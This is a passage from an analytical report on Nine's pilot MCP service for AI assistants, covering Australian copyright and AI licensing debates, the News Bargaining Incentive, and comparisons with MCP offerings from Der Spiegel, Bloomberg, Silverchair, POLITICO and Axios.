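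In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), the Federal Court held that a commercial press-clipping service couldn't rely on its customers' research to claim fair dealing. A technology company that retrieves articles for paying users looks similar to that service. A bank that runs its own assistant for its analysts has a stronger argument, although that argument would be weaker if an agent collected every article on 300 borrowers each night.

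The Act also has exceptions for some temporary copies that computers make in a technical process. These might cover a copy of an article that disappears when the conversation ends, but they are less likely to cover one that the assistant saves. No Australian court appears to have ruled on either kind of copy in an AI assistant.

A company that wants certainty therefore needs a licence, and for retrieval it has few alternatives to dealing directly with publishers. In March 2026 the Copyright Agency (2026) began consulting its members about licences for grounding, including inside companies. It was still consulting them in May, according to its *Collective licensing for AI* (2026).

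### Pasting an article into an assistant

An analyst with a *Financial Review* login can also copy an article from the website and paste it into her AI assistant. The Copyright Agency's guide lists this among everyday activities that usually need permission. The research exception might protect her here too, and her case is stronger because she makes the copy herself. But subscription terms typically specify the number of users and permit only limited copying, so hers may forbid what copyright law would allow. The guide adds that ChatGPT and Copilot require users to hold a licence for any third-party material they enter.

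Many employees probably don't check. The guide cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of staff who used generative AI tools put third-party material into prompts every week.

The collective licence addresses this habit. In May 2025 the Copyright Agency extended its Annual Business Licence to let staff include news articles in prompts and share the results with colleagues. The extension had several conditions:

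- The company must stop an outside AI tool from capturing the article.
- It can't use the licence in place of an available subscription.
- It can't mine the text, or compile datasets for training or "augmenting" AI tools.
- It can't get around technical protection such as a paywall.

Copyright Agency's *Copyright Licence for Businesses* now also lists external sharing of AI outputs, with limits on websites and social media. The original terms allowed sharing only within the business.

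A bank with this licence can let its analyst paste in the five Acme articles, but the licence doesn't supply them. The bank also can't build a library of *Financial Review* articles for its assistant to search. The licence therefore competes with only a small part of what Nine is selling.

The agency's guide illustrates the cost of going without a licence with the example of one employee who downloads 11 *Sydney Morning Herald* articles a month. It puts the unpaid fees at A$67,188 a year, or A$509 an article. The figure overstates what a sensible company would pay because it uses the price of licensing each article separately.

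The agency has settled hundreds of cases of unlicensed use. In one, the New South Wales branch of the Australian Hotels Association had posted newspaper articles on its website. The branch paid for the past use, bought an annual licence and published an apology in three newspapers. Private settlements like this help explain why so few of these questions reach a judge.

### The dispute over a training exception

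Technology companies have asked for a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means copying large amounts of material so that software can find patterns in it. This includes copying material to train AI models. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, listed three options in 2025: such an exception, easier licensing, or no change.

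The government ruled out the exception in October 2025. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Attorney-General Rowland objected that it would let developers use Australian work without permission or payment. She asked an advisory group to consider a paid collective licensing system instead, and a cheaper forum for small copyright claims.

The prime minister took a firmer line in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said companies shouldn't use Australian news to "build or train AI" without the artist's control, including over the price, and called anything less "theft". He was talking about training and didn't mention retrieval, which Nine's pilot offers.

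Two months later Senator David Pocock published government consultation documents that seemed to conflict with the speech. Information Age describes two options in the documents. The first would let a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies train on any unprotected Australian material. The second would let licensing bodies sell access to an industry's work, including work by people who weren't their members. Under both, owners who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. The opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

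AI companies base their case for changing the law on investment and practicality. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic and others were linking billions of dollars in data centres to a change in the law. OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company wasn't ready to discuss local training until Australia resolved the copyright barriers. Developers also can't easily negotiate with every songwriter and blogger. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money in return for a simple way to make overall deals.

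Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, answered that developers could already say what they need "and we'll negotiate a price". His argument is stronger for newspapers than for work by many separate creators, because Nine owns all five titles in the pilot and Microsoft reached an agreement with it.

Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that it accepted the government's decision on text and data mining. It asked instead for a "narrow form of conditional approval" for training, according to Stan (2026) in *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news*. Owners could opt out with a robots.txt file, which specifies the pages of a website that visiting software may collect.

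Australia's two public broadcasters objected. SBS argued that AI companies routinely ignore or bypass these files, and that the companies should be responsible for avoiding wrongdoing. The ABC wanted AI companies to follow the same copyright, defamation and privacy rules as the media, and warned that unequal treatment would speed up the "cannibalisation" of Australian news.

Both objections have merit, but an opt-out would burden Nine less than most copyright owners. A large publisher can change one file on each of its websites and pay someone to watch for violations. It can't use that file to opt out copies of its articles on other people's sites, and opting out now wouldn't remove older articles from existing models.

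Foreign rights holders joined the dispute in October, when the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote to Albanese that opt-outs had failed in the European Union and that the proposals would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. Nine has a direct stake in that market. On 2 November another group, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), noted that the government had released no legislative text. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that later that month a former head of the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, urged the government to leave the matter to negotiation or the courts and warned of a constitutional challenge.

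By early December, a parliamentary committee had backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, and a large law firm was exploring a class action. Bansal (2026) argues in *AI is learning from creators' work* that neither yet resolves the hard question. In *No free pass for AI*, the law firm Hamilton Locke expects draft legislation in early 2027, about when Nine plans its commercial launch.

### The News Bargaining Incentive

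A separate law, the News Bargaining Incentive, uses a charge on advertising revenue to push large platforms to pay for news, whether or not anyone has infringed copyright. It commenced on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's page *News bargaining incentive*.

Platforms can't avoid the new charge by removing news. They could avoid their obligations that way under its predecessor, the 2021 News Media Bargaining Code, as the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* explains.

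According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group has to pay if it meets both of two conditions. It must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with more than 10 million, and it must earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. UTS (2026), a Sydney university, names Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn as the companies that must either pay or make deals.

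The charge is 2.75% of that advertising revenue, measured two years earlier. Deals with publishers reduce the charge, with each dollar paid to a large news group counting as A$1.50 and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one as A$2. The platform needs new deals with at least eight news groups to get any reduction.

A platform with A$4 billion in relevant revenue would face a charge of A$110 million, but deals worth A$73.3 million with large publishers would cancel it. Deals with any single group can offset at most a quarter of the charge, so only the first A$18.3 million paid to Nine would count that year. The platform could carry the excess forward. If it made no deals, it would pay the full charge, and the government would distribute the money to news organisations under a companion law.

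The technology industry remains opposed. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) gives its verdict in the title.

Most AI assistants fall outside the charge. KPMG explains that a standalone service that answers without searching the internet isn't a search service, but a search engine that uses a language model to summarise its results is. Many assistants now answer both ways, so their status is open to dispute. An assistant that counted as a search service would also need enough users and advertising revenue to be charged, and a company funded by subscriptions might have no advertising. The ABC and SBS want the government to extend the scheme to AI companies.

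Microsoft might be able to use its payments to Nine under the Copilot agreement to reduce LinkedIn's charge under the scheme, if the agreement meets the conditions for a deal. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and the rules treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one group. A bank's payments for the pilot have no such effect, because the bank isn't a platform.

Nine expects to record income from the Incentive in the year to June 2027 but to receive the first cash between July and December 2027, according to The Bull. Investors will need to separate this government scheme's income from AI licensing income, or the new AI products could look more successful than they are.

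### How a change in the law would affect the pilot

| Legal outcome | What a company could do without a licence from Nine | Likely effect on the paid connection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeat facts, and rely on untested exceptions for copies | Permission keeps its present value |
| Opt-out system for training | Train models on articles whose owner hasn't opted out | Small, because training doesn't supply today's news |
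| Collective licence for grounding | Retrieve any covered article it can obtain, for a standard fee | Nine has to compete on access and quality |
| Broad exception that includes retrieval | Copy any article it can lawfully open | Permission loses much of its value |
| Court ruling against unlicensed retrieval | Repeat facts, but not copy articles to find them | Permission becomes more valuable |

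The change described in the leaked documents, an opt-out rule for AI training, would do little harm to the pilot. It would do more harm to Nine's position in negotiations with AI developers, who might no longer need its agreement to train on its open pages.

Even the broadest exception in the table wouldn't give AI companies a right to access Nine's archive. An exception stops the owner from suing over a copy, but it doesn't oblige Nine to supply the text or accept requests without a valid token. The Copyright Act also restricts bypassing technical protection, and Parliament would have to change that rule separately.

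The danger for Nine comes from customers who already subscribe. Exceptions for text and data mining often require "lawful access", which a bank with ordinary subscriptions has. The bank could argue that its software may copy whatever its staff may read, then keep those subscriptions and refuse to pay extra for the MCP connection. The News/Media Alliance letter calls lawful access a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

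Nine's contracts could forbid such copying unless the new law overrode them, as Singapore's does for computational data analysis. Even if the law let clients copy articles without paying for permission, a client without Nine's connection would have to build software that signs in, finds the right articles and keeps working when Nine changes its website. Nine could then charge at most roughly what the connection saves a client in building and maintaining that software.

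## How other publishers and data companies offer content through MCP

Several organisations opened MCP servers before Nine announced its pilot, and they differed in whom they admitted, what they sent and what they charged. Two of the best documented, a German magazine's historical archive and a Bloomberg financial data service, appeared within days of each other in October 2026.

### Der Spiegel and the Nazi party's membership files

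Since 21 October 2026, anyone with a free account at *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, has been able to search the Nazi party's membership records through ChatGPT or Claude. Langer (2026) describes the project in *How Der Spiegel brings the Nazi party membership files into ChatGPT*, based on interviews with the team and her own tests of the server. A user can ask, for example, whether a great-grandfather from Kassel joined the party, and the assistant looks for matching index cards, shows scans of the originals and explains them using dozens of *Spiegel* articles.

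The cards aren't exclusive to *Der Spiegel*. The US National Archives put scans of about 12 million of them online earlier in 2026, and several German publishers, including *Bild*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Die Zeit*, turned the scans into search tools. *Die Zeit*'s tool now also covers files on the SA and the SS, the Nazi party's two paramilitary forces. Paying readers had been using *Der Spiegel*'s own tool on its website for half a year, according to *Beim »Spiegel« kann man jetzt mit der Nazi-Kartei chatten* ("You can now chat with the Nazi card index at *Der Spiegel*"; Thaidigsmann, 2026), a satirical column that praises the project.

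*Der Spiegel* charges for the records on its website but only requires registration to access them through the chatbot. That makes sense if the magazine wants new readers, because it can later try to turn the people who register into subscribers. Nine's testers already subscribe, so free access would bring Nine no new contacts.

An assistant that misinterpreted the membership records could give a family a false account of a relative. Two men with the same name are easy to confuse. Party membership doesn't prove that somebody committed a crime, and because the surviving index is incomplete, a man without a card may still have joined.

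*Der Spiegel* could write the instructions for a chatbot on its own website, but it can't do so in ChatGPT or Claude. Langer describes the task there as steering a language model that the magazine can't prompt. Under MCP, a publisher can still influence the model through its tool descriptions and the material its tools return. Its server can also supply general instructions, which the assistant may pass on to the model. The magazine could, for example, send a warning about common names with every list of matches, though the model might ignore it.

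The scans are probably the most useful safeguard, because the reader can compare the answer with the card. The articles also give the model a historian's or reporter's explanation of what a card means, reducing how much it has to infer. Nine could similarly return a link to the original article with every result and add background pieces to its search results on complicated stories.

"Interest has exceeded our expectations," said Gerret von Nordheim, who led the project and is deputy head of the magazine's research and fact-checking department. His team had feared that many people would find the service too hard to set up. However, he was speaking within a week of the launch, when publicity was at its height, and his team's expectations had been low. The subject may also have attracted more people than access through MCP did, since Ole Reissmann, the magazine's head of AI, said the card index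 "works well for everyone" who has published a version of it.

The finding about setup is more useful to Nine. If members of the public can connect a server to a chatbot, bank analysts should be able to as well, although their IT department may have to approve the connection first.

Reissmann also said that such services need "really good data that is not available on the open web". His own example meets that condition only partly, because the scans are public. *Der Spiegel* adds a way to search them and its own articles. Reissmann singled out the articles as the new element, which the chatbot can read and use to give pointers. This is mildly encouraging for Nine, whose product consists of articles. But *Der Spiegel* chose a few dozen articles to explain one collection, whereas Nine wants to sell the whole output of five newsrooms.

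### Financial data with its context attached

Bloomberg's Enterprise MCP covers more than 100 million securities and over 50,000 fields, according to Lagonsin. A field is one kind of fact about a security, such as its closing price or its last dividend. Bloomberg runs the server, and each client controls its own AI agents, including their models and instructions.

Tony McManus, who heads Bloomberg's enterprise data business, said, "Connections were never the hard part." He said some agents reason well but can't answer a basic question about an investment because the data reaches them without enough context. For example, a price of 41.20 could be in American or Australian dollars, and could be the last trade or the day's average. Bloomberg therefore sends the currency, exchange, date and type of price with the number, and can also explain how it calculated the figure.

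The sentences in a news article give more context than a number does on its own, but they still leave some out. "The company said yesterday", for example, means little without a publication date. Nine would have to supply the date and a news or opinion label for every article in its archive.

Bloomberg's service also matches names, stock exchange codes and descriptions to the right security, and links each security to the company that issued it. Matching like this would prevent failures like the earlier search for Acme Mining's exchange code. Nine could give each company a number and attach it to every article about that company, so that searching for its exchange code, current name or former name would find the same articles.

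Every tool description takes up room in the model's input, so the number of tools also matters. Bloomberg built one tool for finding securities and one for finding fields, rather than a separate set for each type of asset. Nine could similarly offer one search tool for all five mastheads, with the masthead as an optional input.

Bloomberg has also written reusable procedures for common jobs, which it calls workflow skills. One retrieves a group of securities as it stood on a past date, so that an analyst testing an investment strategy doesn't include companies that joined later. Another adjusts for events such as share splits. Others check for trades at suspicious prices or possible exposure to sanctions.

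A newspaper could write a procedure for checking a company director before an acquisition. Following it, the model might search under every form of the director's name, include court reports, put the results in date order and look for corrections. It would be less likely to stop after the first five articles. Nine would need to know its clients' work well to write such procedures, which is a good reason to test the service with them.

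The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), another financial data company, offers its first MCP datasets through an online marketplace run by Databricks, a data and AI company. Clients that already keep their data in Databricks can find the datasets there. Nine could use a marketplace to reach companies its sales staff have never met, but the marketplace's owner would then be an intermediary between Nine and its customers, which Nine says it wants to avoid.

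### Scholarly publishers and institutional subscriptions

Academic publishers have long sold subscriptions to whole institutions, so their problem resembles Nine's more closely than *Der Spiegel*'s does. Silverchair, an American company that supplies technology to scholarly publishers, launched its Discovery Bridge on 10 February (Silverchair, 2026). It lets researchers search journals and read articles through an AI assistant, under the publisher's existing access rules.

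According to Silverchair's product page, its Discovery Bridge service reuses the systems that already identify readers and record what their institutions have bought. Nine could likewise use its existing subscriber records, rather than keep a second client list that might not match. If a bank cancelled its subscription to *The Age*, one change would then end its access through both the website and the AI connection.

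The Discovery Bridge provides the full text of the "version of record", the final version that a journal publishes. Earlier drafts of many papers are free online, and an assistant searching the web may find one that lacks a later correction. Similarly, copies of a newspaper's articles on other sites may keep an error after the newspaper has fixed it. Nine could promise clients the version that is current when they retrieve it.

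Tay explains in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* why academic publishers might prefer to offer content through MCP. AI search tools such as Elicit and Consensus spent years building central indexes of research, but many publishers now hesitate to hand over their articles for fear that AI companies will train models on them. With MCP, a publisher can keep its articles and answer requests from AI tools. Wiley, a large academic publisher, does this through its AI Gateway.

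When publishers keep their own articles, the reader's search results are harder to rank. A central index can rank papers from a thousand journals against one another, but an assistant that queries 30 publishers separately gets 30 lists, each in its own order, and has to decide which results matter most. The analyst would notice little of this with one or two newspapers, but she might if every trade magazine, broker and data company the bank uses had its own server.

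Silverchair has begun a pilot in which independent publishers offer their content through a single shared connector, and each keeps its own brand and access rules. An Australian version might carry Nine's titles alongside those of rivals and specialist magazines. Smaller publishers would gain the most, since a bank may not bother to approve a server for one magazine. Nine is large enough to go alone, and a shared connector would make it even easier for clients to compare its coverage with a competitor's. Nine would have more reason to join if clients refused to manage dozens of separate connections.

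Silverchair suggests that publishers experiment with pricing tiers: basic access on the web, enhanced access through MCP and a premium licence for companies. Nine could put the MCP connection in a middle tier for clients whose staff ask occasional questions, and charge more to those that want to store articles or run automated agents. Pricing by intended use would save Nine from counting every retrieval, but it would have to trust clients to choose the right tier or check that they had.

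### News for professional readers

The service most like Nine's is POLITICO's Energy MCP. POLITICO has started testing it with a small group of subscribers to POLITICO Pro Energy, its paid service for people who work in or around the energy industry. The testers are in the United States and Europe, and the trial runs into early 2027, according to Editor and Publisher.

POLITICO and Nine both started with existing professional subscribers, and both will finish testing at about the time Nine hopes to launch. But POLITICO's trial covers only energy policy, so it is easier to judge: editors who know the subject can read a sample of answers and spot the mistakes. The tool descriptions can also be more precise, which should help the model use the service at the right times. Nine's five titles cover subjects from company results to football, so users could ask a much wider range of questions. If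 Nine's trial gives mixed results, it could start its commercial service with the *Financial Review*'s business coverage and add the rest later.

Unlike Nine, POLITICO has also named the assistants it supports, so prospective customers can tell at once whether the service will work with their software.

Axios, another American news company, is preparing to sell its reporting to AI systems in a different form. It planned to launch Axios Direct in September 2026 as three feeds, each for a different kind of customer, according to *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026). The first is for investment companies that will act on the news. Jacquelyn Cameron, Axios's chief revenue officer, compared it to a Bloomberg terminal without the machine.

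There is no confirmation that Axios Direct uses MCP, and a product of this kind doesn't need it. A feed sends each story to the customer as it appears, while an MCP server normally responds only to requests. This is a serious weakness for a fund that trades on news, because if Axios reports a merger at 10.02 and the fund's agent next checks at 10.15, the share price may already have moved. The agent could check every few seconds, but nearly all of those requests would return nothing new.

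A feed also keeps the customer's interests private, but the publisher loses the record of what readers look for and much of its control over copies of its content. Nine can offer both a feed and an MCP connection because it still has its APIs. An investment firm might use the feed for alerts and the MCP connection for background research.

Axios charges an annual fee that depends on the customer's size and the value of the assets it manages. Suppose a fund has ten analysts and A$20 billion in investments. At A$150 per user, the price in the earlier example, the fund would pay A$1,500 a year for news that might save it millions on one bad investment. A fee based on assets comes closer to what the news is worth to the fund, but it would make less sense for a law firm or a mining company. Nine would probably need another measure for those, such as revenue or number of staff.

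Cameron called the feed "an important upsell" for firms that already take Axios Pro Deals, a paid service covering mergers and investments. Nine's prospective customers are also existing subscribers. Selling them an extra product is easier than finding new clients, but the publisher has to make the new product clearly different from the old one. Axios's feed is clearly different because it delivers news faster, whereas Nine is mainly offering convenience.

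### The services compared

| Service | Users | Login | Content returned | Payment | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine's pilot | Selected business subscribers | Required, method undisclosed | Journalism from five titles, in an undisclosed form | Undisclosed | None |
| *Der Spiegel* | Anyone who registers | Free account | Index cards, scans and related articles | Free | Interest above expectations |
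| POLITICO Energy MCP | Some Pro Energy subscribers | Undisclosed | Energy journalism | Testers already subscribe | Trial under way |
| Bloomberg Enterprise MCP | Data Licence Plus clients | Check of the firm's entitlements | Financial data with descriptions | Licence, by category of content | None known |
| Silverchair Discovery Bridge | Researchers, through their institutions | Existing institutional access | Full text of journal articles | Set by publishers, with tiers suggested | None known |
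| Axios Direct (MCP unconfirmed) | Investment companies first | Undisclosed | Feed of Axios reporting | Annual fee by size and assets | None known |

The table's results column is nearly empty, partly because most of these services are only weeks or months old. They give publishers the control over access and terms that Gunasekara and Daudens hoped for in Columbia Journalism Review. They don't yet show that customers will pay extra, and the one service with an encouraging early response is free.

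### Why records and archives may suit MCP better than general news

Nobody can read 12 million index cards, so a person who wants one of them needs a search tool, and a chatbot that understands ordinary questions saves effort. Bloomberg's 50,000 fields are similarly hard to search, because few people remember the code for each. But a newspaper is already arranged for reading. An analyst can look over the front page of the *Financial Review* in two minutes and learn about things she would never have thought to ask about.

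Records are also easier to check. A card gives a specific date of birth, and a share closed at a specific price, so the reader can compare the answer with the source almost at a glance. To check a summary of five articles, she has to read all five, which takes up most of the time the summary saved her.

News publishers also compete with the open web, because an assistant with web search can find most general news on other sites, as one did with BBC stories in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. It can't find the contents of a licensed database this way, and it would struggle to find handwritten records that nobody else has made searchable.

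The Swedish National Archives has opened an MCP server for testing. It suggests that people use the server to summarise old travel diaries, read court records from the 1600s or find out who sat on the boards of Swedish companies in the 1910s. This kind of material benefits from being offered through MCP because little of it is easy to find elsewhere.

Yet the last of those suggestions also points to the best argument for business journalism. A bank deciding whether to lend to a company may want to know which boards its chairman has sat on, which of those companies failed and what he said at the time. The answers are scattered across decades of the *Financial Review*. Used this way, a newspaper archive is much like a database, and an ordinary web search can't reproduce it if the older articles are locked or missing from the web. How much of this Nine can sell will depend on its work to digitise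 the archive and on how far back it lets clients search.

Current specialist news can also be scarce. POLITICO Pro's subscribers pay for energy coverage that general newspapers don't provide, and Axios expects investment firms to pay for its reporting on deals. The *Financial Review*'s reporting on private companies is scarce because those companies publish little about themselves. Such articles become much less scarce once other outlets repeat the main facts, sometimes within an hour. The details stay behind the paywall, such as who opposed the deal, how the lenders reacted and what the earlier offer was. A bank is more likely than a casual reader to need them.

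Reissmann's rule therefore seems right for general news but too strict for business reporting. To apply it, Nine could take a few hundred of its clients' real questions and count how many an assistant can answer well from the open web. If the web is enough for 80% of them, Nine should market the connection for the other 20%, which are probably questions about exclusives, private companies and the distant past. *Brisbane Times* and *WAtoday* would be worth including only if they also helped answer questions that the open web can't answer well, perhaps with local planning and court reports that no other outlet publishes.

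### Is Nine the first in Australia?

Nine calls its pilot the first authenticated business MCP service of its kind in Australia, but whether that's true depends on what "of its kind" means.

Atlassian, a software company founded in Sydney, already had an MCP server that business customers could use through their employers' sign-in systems. The server gives AI assistants access to a company's own projects and documents, so it doesn't compete with newspapers, but it is an authenticated business service.

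If "of its kind" means any licensed information for organisations, the claim is doubtful. Bloomberg, which has clients in Australia, launched Enterprise MCP about a month before Nine's announcement. Silverchair's service began in February, and Australian universities subscribe to journals from many international publishers. It seems likely that at least one of those clients or universities connected before late November, which would mean an Australian organisation was using paid content through an authenticated MCP service before Nine's testers became public. However, neither Bloomberg nor Silverchair has named such a customer.

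The claim is strongest if it refers to an Australian news publisher offering its journalism to business subscribers. *Der Spiegel* is German and serves the public, and POLITICO's testers are in the United States and Europe. No earlier Australian service of this kind is publicly known. But a rival could have tested one privately with a single bank, and neither would have had much reason to announce it.

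Even on that reading, Nine is only the first to run a trial. Another Australian publisher could still start selling a similar service before early 2027, and the open standard would make it fairly quick to build. Clients choosing between the two would care less about which came first than about the reporting, the price and whether the service works with the assistant they already have.
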